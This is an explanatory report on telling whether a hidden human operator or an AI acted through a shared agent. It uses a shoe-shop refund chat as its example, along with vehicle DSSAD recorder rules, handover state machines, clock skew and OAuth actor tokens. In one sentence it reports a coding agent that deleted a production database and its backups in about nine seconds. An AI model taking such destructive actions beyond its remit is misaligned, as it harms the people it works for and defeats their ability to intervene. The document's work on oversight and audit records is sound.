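# Establishing whether a human or an AI acted when both control one agent

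## What it means for a human and an AI to share one agent

Many services that look like a single automated agent, such as support chats, driverless taxis and household robots, have people behind them who can correct the software, steer it or take over. Customers and passers-by see one name and one stream of actions. When something goes wrong, or unusually well, somebody has to work out whether the human or the AI did it.

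In an invented example, a customer writes to a shoe shop's support chat, where an assistant named Robin answers. His boots, which he bought with a pair of socks, have split at the seam after 45 days. An AI model drafts a reply: "I'm sorry about the seam on your boots. The 30-day return window has closed, so we can't refund them. You'll get an email confirming this within the hour." A member of staff, watching without the customer's knowledge, changes the middle sentence to "The 30-day return window has closed, but we'll refund them anyway" and sends the reply. The AI then issues a refund through the shop's payment system. It refunds £93 instead of the £84 the boots cost, because it includes the socks. As far as the customer can tell, Robin wrote the reply and issued the refund.

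Robin is the agent, the single outward identity (an account, a chat persona, a vehicle, a robot) through which actions reach the world, whoever produces them. The member of staff is the operator, a human who can act through the agent or steer it. The shop, which puts the agent into use and employs the operator, is the deployer, and the customer is the recipient. The industry uses some of these words differently. In support-desk software, "agent" often means a human member of staff, and AI developers often use "operator" for the business that deploys a model.

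### The forms of sharing

Control can be shared in several ways, and one product often offers more than one of them.

- In a full takeover the AI stops and the operator produces everything. UltraCart's *AI supervisor*, a tool for overseeing AI voice agents, lets a human supervisor disconnect the AI in the middle of a call and carry on in its place.
- In remote assistance a human at a distance gives answers or advice while the AI keeps executing the task. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's cars ask a remote worker for information and can use or reject the advice that comes back.
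- With approval, the AI proposes an action and waits. Contact-centre software from Webex has "moderated" actions, which the AI prepares and a human must approve.
- With editing, the AI writes a draft and a human changes it before it goes out, as support staff do in Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets*.
- Hidden instructions go to the AI and never to the recipient. An UltraCart supervisor can type "Confirm the order number before continuing", and the AI may work it into what it says next.
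- In blended control, human and AI commands merge into one command at the same moment. *SAPS* (2026) combines an operator's remote commands to a robot with the output of a pretrained model that controls the same robot.

Remote assistance is easy to confuse with teleoperation, in which a human at a distance directly controls the agent's movements or outputs. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. Most of the industry stays within that limit, but Tesla states in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven self-driving companies, that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Advice can matter as much as direct control. The same report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed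 a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, even though the software was driving the whole time.

Robotics researchers tend to put takeover and blending on a single scale. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats all-or-nothing switching as a special case of blending, and *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a continuum from full human to full robot control, with a single number setting the mix. A single scale makes sense for designing a controller, but the two are very different for finding out afterwards who acted, because only a takeover happens at a particular moment that a log can record.

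Editing and hidden instructions can produce exactly the same text, so nobody can tell from the finished message how the person and the AI arrived at it. Suppose the operator in the refund chat had left the draft alone and sent the AI a private note, "waive the window for him". Robin's reply could have been word for word the same, even though the operator wrote none of it. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing for online mental health support, makes the related point that two responses with similar wording can carry different social meanings depending on how the person and the AI arrived at them.

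Control passes to the operator in a takeover and returns to the AI in a handback. Either one is a silent switch if the recipient gets no sign of it. UltraCart lets supervisors choose between a "graceful" takeover, in which the AI tells the caller that a person is about to join, and an immediate one, in which the AI leaves the call without saying so. On the phone, a change of voice will usually reveal the switch, but text has no such cue. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how a human representative who takes over from Salesforce's Agentforce continues in the same email thread, so whether the customer notices probably depends on the signature.

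The hidden human can be the agent's user rather than someone working for the deployer. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) describes a demonstration of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, which booked restaurants and bought concert tickets but handed control to its user when it needed a password or card details. The user knew who was typing, but the ticket seller's website, the recipient in this case, probably had no way to distinguish the user's input from the agent's.

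### Five questions inside "who did it?"

The question "Who refunded the socks?" contains five questions: who composed the content, who issued the command, who authorised it, who could have stopped it, and who is accountable for it. When someone writes a letter, signs it and posts it, all five have the same answer, so there is no reason to separate them.

The sociologist Erving Goffman similarly divided the speaker into three roles in *Forms of Talk* (1981): the animator, who utters the words; the author, who chooses the sentiments and the wording; and the principal, whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. A person reading a deposition aloud animates the words without being their author or principal. Goffman's roles correspond roughly to issuing, composing and answering. Authorising and stopping need to be separate roles once software can act on permission that somebody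 gave months earlier, and can act faster than anyone can read.

Both matter in the refund chat because of how the shop handles refunds. The shop lets operators waive the return window for faulty goods. Last spring an administrator set a rule that the AI may issue refunds of up to £100 without asking. Every refund waits in a queue for 30 seconds, while the operator's screen shows a Cancel button.

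| | The reply | The £93 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Who composed it? | The AI (25 words) and the operator (3 words) | The operator chose to refund the boots; the AI set the amount |
| Who issued it? | The operator, by pressing Send | The AI |
| Who authorised it? | The operator | The administrator, through the £100 rule |
| Who could have stopped it? | The operator | The operator, for 30 seconds |
| Who must answer to the customer? | The shop | The shop |

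The administrator's role in the table is realistic. In Zendesk's product, most actions that change data, including refunds, still need a human's approval, but Zendesk (2026) announced in February that administrators can mark custom actions as pre-approved. The AI then carries them out without asking the person handling the ticket. An administrator who uses this setting authorises a class of actions without reviewing each one.

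"Could have stopped it" is the answer most likely to be true only in theory. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists four things a person needs to be able to really intervene: authority, access to the relevant information, tools and time. The operator in the refund chat has the authority, a Cancel button and half a minute to press it. But if her screen shows only "Refund £93.00", she can't know about the socks, and it would be odd to blame her for not cancelling. Often the person has too little time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which catalogues failures between people and AI agents, includes a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds.

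Official definitions do not always separate the five questions. BSI (2023) defines remote driving to include steering, braking, and monitoring the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention. Under that wording, someone who monitors a screen for an hour without touching the controls has been driving. A log that followed this definition would show a human driving even when the software issued every command, though there may be good reasons for a rule that treats the watcher as a driver.

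Jarmak separates the record of who contributed to a piece of work from responsibility for accepting and using it. In her example, a project's maintainer adopts a code contribution. The original author keeps the credit, and the maintainer answers for putting the code into the product. The shop is in the maintainer's position, so it owes the customer an explanation regardless of who wrote which words. Theories of responsibility differ on who inside the shop should bear the £9.

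At least one proposal for AI systems would record several of these answers for every action. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes that each log entry list the chain of parties behind the request, the planner that selected the action, the executor that issued it, the tool, the authority in force at the time and the constraints the system checked. Besanson argues that a log recording only "the agent decided X" loses the difference between a delegated decision and an autonomous one. Besanson has tried the design on a simulated purchasing task but not in a working business. It also has no field for who could have stopped the action, which was the operator's main role in the £9 mistake.

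### Three errors a silent switch invites

Someone who does not know about a switch can credit human work to the AI. If the operator takes over Robin for ten minutes to calm a furious customer and the log doesn't record this, the shop's figures will make the AI look good with furious customers, and the shop may cut the staff who were calming them. Some companies have deliberately presented human work as AI. Outsiders have a similar problem with driverless cars, because all seven companies in the Markey report refused to disclose how often their remote workers step in. Waymo does publish that about 70 of these workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. That is too few for people to be secretly driving most of the cars, but they could still be giving brief help often.

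The opposite error credits AI work to a human. Zendesk's instructions tell support staff that replies and actions they approve go out under their own names, and its *About auto assist* states that customers are not aware of the AI. A customer who gets a carefully worded answer from a named person may be reading text that the person approved in two seconds. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) gives some evidence of how readily people make this mistake. In one experiment, a person repeated a chatbot's words aloud, face to face with participants who did not know where the words came from. The vast majority did not sense anything robotic, unlike participants who read a chatbot's words on a screen. In another experiment, participants knew that a chatbot might be involved, and those who met a person face to face were more likely to conclude that the person was only pretending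 to be a chatbot. Chatbots in 2015 were poor conversationalists, so participants were persuaded by the human speaker rather than by the words. A current model's words would be much harder to recognize as AI-written.

The effect can occur without an AI. *No one noticed when this man's speech was fed to him* (Jarrett, 2015) describes the psychologist Stanley Milgram's unpublished work on people who speak another person's words, and a revival of that work in which a man voiced the words of a 12-year-old.

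A mixed action can also be credited to just one of the parties. Crediting the refund to the AI alone hides the operator's decision to waive the window, while crediting it to the operator alone blames her for the socks. Asking her afterwards may not settle who did what. *Souffleur* (2026), which presents a display for voice conversations with an AI, cites earlier findings that people lose track of which ideas came from an AI, especially ideas they later elaborated themselves.

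Crediting one party alone can be even more misleading when control is blended. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* notes that a directly blended command may be worse than following either party alone. If the human steers left around a post and the software steers right, the average of their commands steers the agent into the post. Neither command would have caused the collision alone, so an investigator who attributes it to only one party will be wrong.

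### Choosing the unit

All of this assumes agreement on what counts as one action. The unit of attribution is the stretch of activity that gets a single answer about who acted. It can be a whole session, a message, a sentence, or a tool call, which is one command from an AI model to another piece of software, such as the payment system. In a robot or vehicle, it can also be a control tick, which is one cycle of a loop that runs many times a second.

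*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) treats the session as the unit, rating each conversation on a five-step scale of human control that runs from the AI handling the task alone to continuous human involvement. The human in that study is the AI's user, not a hidden operator, and one label per conversation is probably enough for comparing 250,000 of them. The refund chat would most likely be labeled "minimal human input". A manager who used that label to find out who broke the returns policy would blame the AI, even though its draft had upheld the policy.

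Looking at each sentence and tool call separately shows that the AI wrote the apology and the line about the email, the operator wrote the sentence granting the refund, and the AI made the refund call. This correctly attributes the policy exception to the operator and the socks to the AI, which the session label could not do.

Dividing an agent's activity into smaller units does not always give a better account of who acted. The AI wrote eight of the eleven words in the sentence that granted the refund, including "refund them", but it had written them as part of a refusal. *PeerPen* likewise concludes that the share of text from each side does not settle authorship. In the school bus case, taking the control tick as the unit would leave out the human, because the software issued every steering and braking command. The remote worker appears only if the unit is the whole manoeuvre, including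 the question the car sent and the answer it received. In a milder example from *Souffleur*, 68 of the 75 operations on one participant's workspace came from automatic extraction, 7 from the AI agent and none from the participant, although the software was sorting a conversation in which she had been one of the two speakers.

So the unit has to be set before anyone asks who acted. Otherwise, whoever writes up the incident can influence the answer through the choice of unit. The shop can blame its software by reporting the session, or its employee by reporting the message she sent. Jarmak, writing about code that programmers constantly merge and rearrange, advises picking the smallest unit that survives the workflow and still represents the decision under review. In the refund chat, those units are the sentence and the tool call, provided the shop keeps the AI's draft with the final text,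 as Webex does when it stores the original suggestion along with any changes. If the shop keeps only the message as sent, nobody can tell later which sentence the operator changed.

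## Recording who holds control at each moment

A control record is a log of who controlled an agent and when control changed. For the shoe shop, it might show that the AI ran Robin until 14:05, an operator then took over, and the AI resumed at 14:17. Anyone who later has to explain a message sent at 14:10 can look up who was in control. Vehicle regulators have probably worked out such records in more detail than anyone in customer service, because drivers and software already pass control back and forth on public roads, where a mistake can kill someone.

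### The recorder in an automated car

In an automated car, the record comes from the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Law Insider's *Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) definition* gives its aim as making clear "who was requested to drive" and "who was actually driving". These can differ, and a log with a single column for "in control" can't record both. If a car asks its driver to take over and he goes on reading for five seconds, the software is driving during that time, although the driver is supposed to be.

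The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and sets its own speed for long stretches while someone in the driver's seat stays available. The original version applies only to passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, on roads that pedestrians and cyclists can't use. The DSSAD in such a car must record:

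- activation of the system
- deactivation, with one of four causes: the driver used the off switch, steered against the system, accelerated while holding the wheel, or braked while holding the wheel
- a transition demand, which is the car's request that the driver take over, with one of seven causes: a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, a driver who has left the seat or unbuckled, a system failure, an override with the brake, or an override with the accelerator
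- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as stopping the car when the driver doesn't respond
- a detected collision, a signal that triggers the car's ordinary crash recorder, and any severe failure of the system or the vehicle.

Each entry records the type of event, the reason if there is one, the date, and the time in hours, minutes and seconds. The time must be accurate to within one second.

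The cause of each change in control is probably the most useful part of the record for attribution. An entry that shows only "off" would look the same whether the driver took over by calmly pressing a button or by wrenching the wheel, but a driver who wrenched the wheel probably objected to what the software was doing. In a support chat, it would help to know whether the operator chose to step in, the AI asked for help, or the customer demanded a human.

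The entry for suppressed input matters because the system may sometimes suppress the driver's steering, so a driver with both hands on the wheel may not be the one steering. Pressing the accelerator switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. A driver can therefore be making the car go faster while the software still steers, and the separate entry for a transition demand caused by the accelerator covers this case.

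Under Regulation 157, a driver also can't activate the automated system unless the recorder (the DSSAD) is working, and if the recorder fails during a drive, the car must prompt the driver to take over. The driver can override the system at any time, whether or not the recorder is working. A company with hidden operators could copy this by having the AI stop whenever the log is down. Someone reviewing that period later would know that only a human could have acted. Blocking the operator instead would be dangerous in a robot or a vehicle, since she may need to stop it.

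A footnote to Regulation 157 mentions a recorder capacity of 2,500 time-stamped entries as the equivalent of six months' use, or about 14 entries a day. The European Union's 2022 rule for fully automated vehicles recommends the same number and allows new entries to overwrite the oldest ones once the memory is full. A capacity of 2,500 entries is probably enough for a private car but not for a busy support desk. If operators take over Robin 20 times a day and each takeover produces five entries, the memory fills in 25 days, and new entries would overwrite the record of a sale before the shop's 30-day return window closed.

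These limits make more sense given what regulators wanted the DSSAD for. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, a page that tracks the UN project, describes it as giving "particular attention to liability issues". However, according to the session report in UNECE's *UN R157* (2022), the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) agreed in September 2022 that the main objective was to monitor overall safety performance and to identify when the automated system was in control. GRVA did not regard settling liability as the primary goal, though others may use the data for that. A one-second tolerance is fine for calculating how many hours the software drove last month, but much less satisfactory for working out who turned the wheel just before a collision.

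Access to the data is also uneven. The carmakers' association OICA told the same session, in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), that Regulation 157 had no common requirements for how long data stays available, who can get it and how they retrieve it. Some countries also wanted cars to store extra data, such as location.

### Remote operators in the vehicle rules

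Regulation 157 deals with a human in the driver's seat. The European Union's 2022 rule is closer to the case of a hidden operator, because its list of events includes requests from the automated driving system to the "remote intervention operator" and requests or input from that operator. Each entry also records the car's position, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running.

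These two entries suit remote assistance but not remote driving. The French government's transport directorate (DGITM, 2024) quotes the European definition, under which the remote intervention operator "shall not drive" and the automated system still does all the driving. The rule allows limited manual driving for maintenance or after the car has brought itself to a safe stop. A person outside the car may do this by remote control, but only at up to 6 km/h, within 10 metres and in direct sight of the car. Tesla's remote driving, at up to 16 km/h from another location, doesn't fit either description.

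A log that follows the rule could also show that an operator replied without showing the reply, because the rule covers only the type of event and, "as appropriate", the reason. In the Waymo school bus case, the important fact was that the remote worker's reply was incorrect. A log for a chat agent or a robot that adopts this part of the rule should also include the operator's words.

Two newer sets of rules apply to automated driving in general. In June 2026, the UN forum approved UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, but neither had immediate legal force. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that Regulation 185 was still a draft. It counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than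 one-fifth of the participating countries object. The global technical regulation depends on each country, which is expected to start incorporating it into its own rules or give written reasons if it decides it can't, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses and lorries as well as some lighter vehicles, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Both texts put more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and its monitoring of cars in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. UN News reports that vehicles must carry a DSSAD. The details in the supporting documents suggest a richer record than Regulation 157 requires:

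- UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* calls for time-stamped events such as activation, deactivation, fallback responses, and departures from the conditions the system was designed for. It adds continuous data on the car's motion and sensors around a triggering event such as a collision.
- An April 2026 correction, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), makes camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it.
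- Under the draft UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data may sit in the car or elsewhere, but people must be able to retrieve them through an interface that follows a public standard. If the car has manual controls, its own display must be able to show when the system was activated and deactivated.

Continuous data and images could help establish the order of events logged within the same second. If the car swerves between two entries with the same timestamp, the motion data may show whether the swerve began before or after the driver touched the wheel.

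The position on remote operators is much less clear. UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a proposal for the next version, finds 19 references to "remote" in Regulation 185 but a definition only for remote termination. It asks GRVA to define remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote intervention, and to say which of them the regulation covers. UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were meant to have the same meaning. Both refer to a system that needs help with a tactical decision while it continues driving. UNECE's *ADS IWG*, from the group responsible for the text, lists remote assistance among the subjects that the original versions did not address, and the DSSAD among existing items that need improvement. A separate change request, UNECE's *ADS*, would delete two examples of remote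 intervention from the guidance because the second phase of work is already dealing with the topic.

It is unclear how far a manufacturer approved under Regulation 185 will have to log help from remote staff, or which kinds of help would count. For now, the European pair of entries is the better model, with a further entry for when a remote human starts and stops driving.

### The handover as a state machine

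An accurate record of control switches requires a precise definition of a switch. Engineers usually define one with a state machine, which specifies a fixed set of states, exactly one of which is active at any time, and the allowed transitions between them. A takeover and handback can be split into five states.

| State | Who can act | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The AI | Who asked for the switch, and why |
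| Acceptance | The AI | Which operator agreed, and when |
| Overlap | Both | When it began, and whose command wins |
| Sole control | The operator | When the AI's commands stopped having any effect |
| Release | The operator, until the AI confirms | When she offered control back, and when the AI took it |

Either the human or the AI can start a transfer of control. When a human operator seizes control, the request and acceptance happen at the same time, as when a driver overrides lane keeping by grabbing the wheel.

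A request for a human to take over can also go unanswered. Under Regulation 157, the car must step up its warnings within four seconds of a transition demand, and it must be able to stop itself if the driver never responds. A chat assistant may tell a customer "I'm getting a colleague" at 3 a.m., when no one is on duty. If the software logs that request as a takeover, it will attribute everything the AI writes for the rest of the night to a human.

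Acceptance of control needs some evidence that the person is present and attentive. Under Regulation 157, a driver responding to a transition demand must take hold of the wheel, and the system must also confirm that the driver is attentive, from a gaze towards the road or the mirrors or from head movements directed at the driving task. A click on "Accept" by an operator with five other chats open is weaker evidence of attention, so it would be useful to also record the time of her first keystroke in the conversation.

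Simple logs leave out periods when human and software control overlap. Regulation 157 allows a steering aid to stay on after deactivation and fade gradually, so that the driver gets used to steering again. It also allows the car to delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of collision has passed. In both cases, the human and the software are each partly driving for a short period, which an investigator has to treat as blended control.

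Software agents have their own form of overlap, which comes from queues. Suppose the AI orders a refund, which enters Robin's 30-second queue, and ten seconds later an operator takes control. The money leaves 20 seconds into her sole control, so a log based only on the times of the payment and the takeover will show that she sent it. To avoid this, the software can label every action with the name of whoever held control when the command was given, or it can freeze the queue at each takeover and make the operator approve or cancel what is in it. Freezing the queue is safer, but it gives her more to read when she is probably busiest.

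Pilots hand over control with a spoken exchange. The pilot who is flying says "You have the controls", the other answers "I have the controls", and the first repeats "You have the controls". This is meant to prevent a situation where each pilot thinks the other is flying. In an airliner, the cockpit voice recorder also captures the exchange, which leaves a record of the handover. In most aircraft, though, both sets of controls still work after the exchange, so the two pilots can still push in opposite directions.

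On Meta's Messenger, a business can connect its bot and its staff inbox as separate apps, and only one app at a time holds "thread control", the right to reply to a customer. That app can pass control to another, other apps can request it, and an app that the business has designated as primary can take it back. Apps without control can still follow the conversation. This prevents the bot and the staff from answering at once, and each transfer produces an event that the business can log. But an app can pass control without the recipient accepting it, so a bot can hand a customer to an inbox that nobody is watching.

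An agent with a hidden operator needs both the lock used in messaging and the spoken confirmation used in the cockpit. The lock stops the party without control from sending commands, so the record shows who was allowed to act, not just who was supposed to. The confirmation is also needed because the person holding the lock may be away.

Editing and hidden instructions don't fit neatly into these states, because they involve no takeover. The European entry for an operator's input fits them better, because control stays with the AI and the log shows when a human contributed something.

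### When two clocks disagree

The control record and the record of actions often come from different machines. Suppose a delivery robot stops at a kerb and a remote operator takes over. The robot logs its movements by its own clock, while the operator's console logs takeovers and handbacks by another. The clocks may differ by up to one second in either direction, and a command takes 250 milliseconds to travel from the console to the robot.

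The operator presses "take over" at 14:05:20.000 and "hand back" at 14:05:32.000 by the console's clock. The commands reach the robot a quarter of a second later, at 14:05:20.250 and 14:05:32.250. Allowing for a clock error of one second either way, the takeover happened between 14:05:19.250 and 14:05:21.250 on the robot's clock, and the handback between 14:05:31.250 and 14:05:33.250.

| What the robot did | Time on the robot's clock | Who was in control |
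|---|---|---|
| Braked at the kerb | 14:05:18.900 | The AI |
| Turned left | 14:05:20.600 | Can't be settled |
| Drove forward | 14:05:26.000 | The operator |
| Hit a parked bicycle | 14:05:31.800 | Can't be settled |

An investigator who only compares the two logs can't safely blame the operator for either the left turn or the bicycle, even though both times fall between 20 and 32 seconds.

The clocks hardly drift in 12 seconds, so the difference between them must be practically the same at the takeover and at the handback. The AI could have made the left turn only if the robot's clock was more than 0.35 seconds ahead of the console's, and could have hit the bicycle only if the robot's clock was at least 0.45 seconds behind. These can't both be true, so the operator made the turn, hit the bicycle, or did both.

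The best remedy is to have the robot record, by its own clock, when each command from the console arrives. If it logs the takeover at 14:05:20.700 and the handback at 14:05:32.700, then the AI made the left turn and the operator hit the bicycle. Any disagreement between the clocks no longer matters, because the robot's clock has timed both the switches and the movements. Network delay doesn't matter either, because the robot logs when a command arrives, not when the operator sent it.

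The delay still matters for judging the operator. If video also takes 250 milliseconds to reach her, she sees the bicycle a quarter of a second late, and her command takes another quarter of a second to arrive. At 10 miles per hour, a vehicle travels about 2.2 metres in that half-second, not counting her reaction time. The record may correctly show that she was in control even though she had no chance of avoiding the collision.

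Short takeovers are the hardest to deal with when the clocks are separate. In the example, the operator was certainly in control for only 10 of the 12 seconds, because the clock error makes one second at each end uncertain. If she had taken over for two seconds or less, no one could have proved from the two logs that any particular movement was hers. Recipients are also least likely to notice such quick corrections.

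The vehicle rules allow more clock error than the example does. Regulation 157 lets a clock be one second off in either direction, so two clocks that each meet the standard can disagree by two seconds. With that much error, the takeover could have happened as early as 18.250 on the robot's clock, and nobody could be sure who braked at the kerb either. The rule's timestamps also have no fractions of a second, which makes the comparison even less precise.

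Recording the order of entries can help where exact times don't. Under the European rule, several entries may share a timestamp as long as the data show which came first. Numbering the entries shows their order within a single log. To connect two logs, the console can include in each command the number of the last entry it had received from the robot. The robot must have made that entry before the console sent the command, whatever the clocks show.

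For cars with an ordinary crash recorder, the European rule requires that investigators be able to retrieve the automated system's events from at least the last 30 seconds before the crash trigger. The data must show how long before the trigger each event happened, instead of its date and clock time. If nothing happened in those 30 seconds, the data must at least include the last activation and deactivation since the car was switched on, so a long uneventful drive doesn't leave a gap. UNECE's rule for ordinary crash recorders also leaves out the date and time of an event. Leaving out dates and clock times protects the driver's privacy, and the data still gives a reliable order of events inside the car. But the data is hard to match with records from a remote operator's console, so an investigator who suspects a remote takeover also needs the full DSSAD log.

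### What happens when the record becomes a crash report

Regulators and the public rarely see control records. They see forms that a company fills in after a crash, which can leave out much of what the records contain.

In the United States, companies report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA. In July 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* described a new Tesla report about a Model Y in Houston (Walford, 2026). The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. A remote operator then drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 miles per hour. Walford writes that this was the first report in which Tesla entered "Remote" in the field for the driver or operator, although two earlier incidents, in July 2025 and January 2026, had also involved remote intervention. A search of that field for remote-operator crashes would have found only one of the three.

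The form already had a suitable option, so the error came from the person or process that chose the answer. A company could reduce such errors by filling in the field automatically from the control record. A single field would still leave out part of what happened. In Houston, the software had presumably driven the car into the dead end before the human hit the stump. In the school bus case, the field would show no remote driver at all.

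The rule on which crashes to report also distorts the data. Under the order that NHTSA issued in 2021, a crash counts if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers almost 900 metres in that time. Its driver could switch the system off, drive for 29 seconds and crash through carelessness, and the crash would still count. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew its crash reporting for another three years, with changes that it said would reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

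The window is deliberately wide so that investigators see crashes in which the automation disengaged shortly before impact. If the rule counted only crashes in which the automation was on at impact, a system that disengaged one second earlier would appear to have had no part in the collision. It is a mistake, though, to read the resulting totals as the number of crashes the software caused.

*NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July that federal investigators had found that the driver in a fatal crash overrode Tesla's driver-assistance system. The system was engaged, so a record with a single on/off column would show "on" and suggest that the software was in control. A record in the style of Regulation 157 would have a separate entry for the override, showing whether the driver had used the wheel, the brake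 or the accelerator.

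## Giving the human and the AI separate identities in the log

A control record shows who was in charge of Robin at 14:10, but not what Robin did. The shop's payment system keeps its own log of refunds, with the time of each one and the account that made it. If the AI and the operators all use the account "robin", the log lists every refund under "robin". To find out who made one, the shop has to match the refund log to the control record by time, and the two systems' clocks may not be in sync.

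Audit logs record accounts because the software can check only the account. Someone who logs in receives a credential, such as a key or a session code, and the system treats every request with that credential as coming from the account's owner. It can't detect whether a person or a program sent the request.

When people and the AI share an account, the log can therefore attribute refunds to a staff member who never saw them, because the AI used her login, or attribute an operator's decisions to the AI, because she used the agent's login. Sharing also makes it harder to set different refund limits. The shop lets the AI refund up to £100, and it might want to let operators refund up to £500. With one account, the payment system has to apply the same limit to both, and the shop would probably pick the higher one so that its operators can do their jobs.

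### How many organisations can't tell

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents. The alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Baron (2026) words the finding more carefully in the full report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, writing that 68% could not "very clearly" tell the two apart. The figure therefore presumably includes people who can usually tell but not always.

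There are other reasons to be cautious about the survey. Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. Also, 18% of respondents reported no use of AI agents, so some of the 68% may have had no agent actions to distinguish.

In 43% of the organisations surveyed, agents used shared or generic accounts, and in 31% they worked under a human user's identity. Only 36% gave an agent its own dedicated identity. These groups overlap because one organisation can use different arrangements for different agents.

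In another result, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or the initiator. This and the headline result can both be true, because knowing who started a task doesn't show whether that person or the AI carried out a particular step.

These figures mostly concern AI agents that borrow accounts from people or other software. They don't measure how often people work through an agent's account, as Robin's operators do.

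### Tokens that name both parties

The first remedy is to give the AI and each operator separate credentials. The AI could sign in as "robin-ai" and the operator as "operator-17". The customer would still see Robin, because the name in the log doesn't have to match the name in the chat window. The payment system could also limit the AI's refunds to £100 while letting operators refund more.

The credentials should also expire quickly. Most modern systems issue a token, a small piece of data that a program attaches to each request to show what it may do. If somebody copies an operator's token into the AI's software, the AI can act in her name until the token expires. A token that lasts a minute therefore limits the damage, and the doubt about who acted, much more than one that lasts a month. In Baron's survey, 20% of respondents reported that their agents' credentials changed continuously or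 with every use, while 33% didn't know how often they changed.

With separate identities, the payment system needs to know that operator-17 is acting as Robin and not on her own behalf. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) provides a standard way to show this. OAuth is a widely used system for giving one program limited access to another. The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, a token names only the party represented, so the system that receives it can't tell that anyone else is involved. Under delegation, the token names both the party represented, in the "sub" (subject) field, and the party acting, in the "act" (actor) field.

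Suppose a customer tells Robin that a £140 pair of boots never arrived. The AI looks up the parcel at 14:04:50, and an operator takes over at 14:05:05. Before the takeover, the AI's token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "exp": 1796133930,
  "sub": "robin",
  "act": { "sub": "robin-ai" }
}
```

After the takeover, the operator's software would use this one:

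```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "exp": 1796133965,
  "sub": "robin",
  "act": { "sub": "operator-17" }
}
```

The first two lines name the login service that issued the token and the payment system that should accept it. The long number is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The AI's token expires at 14:05:30 and the operator's at 14:06:05. The tokens have the same subject, because the AI and the operator both act as Robin, but different actors. With impersonation, neither token would have an "act" line, and the payment log would show "robin" both times.

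Under the standard, issuing the second token doesn't cancel the first unless the system has its own rule for ending old tokens. The AI could keep making refunds for 25 seconds after the operator took over, unless a lock like the one in Messenger stopped it. Even without a lock, the system would correctly log a late refund as the AI's, because the refund would arrive with the AI's token.

The operator should get a new token, not one obtained by exchanging the AI's. The standard can show a chain of delegation by nesting earlier actors inside the current one. If the operator's software exchanged the AI's token, the result could list the AI as an earlier actor, as though the AI had passed its authority to her. Each further takeover and handback could add another name. According to Jones and colleagues, the receiving system must ignore those earlier names when it decides what to allow, so including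 them would mostly cause confusion.

The name "operator-17" does not prove that the actor is a person. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes also giving each actor a type, such as "ai_agent". He warns against inferring the actor from the client ID, which identifies the application that asked for the token, because several agents can share one application. Robin's AI and its operators may well use the same support software, in which case the client ID would be the same before and after a takeover. The proposal is an internet draft, a working document rather than a standard, and this version expired on 1 November 2026.

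Tokens work well for full takeovers because they identify whoever sent the command. They are much less useful for editing and hidden instructions. If the operator sends the AI a private note and the AI then makes a refund, the token correctly identifies the AI, but the operator doesn't appear at all.

### Testing three audit formats on a takeover

Her part could still go into the audit record. Two internet drafts propose records for AI agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a log format that links entries by hash chaining, which helps to expose later changes. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and any outside services each keep records of the same task. Besanson's SARC framework, which has separate entries for planner and executor, is a third option.

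| | Sharif | Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Besanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf | No field | The party represented, plus a delegation chain | A call chain that starts with the original requester |
| Who chose the action | The agent | No separate field | The planner |
| Who carried it out | The agent | The actor, with a type and an ID | The executor |
| Which tool | Tool name | Target and operation | Tool |
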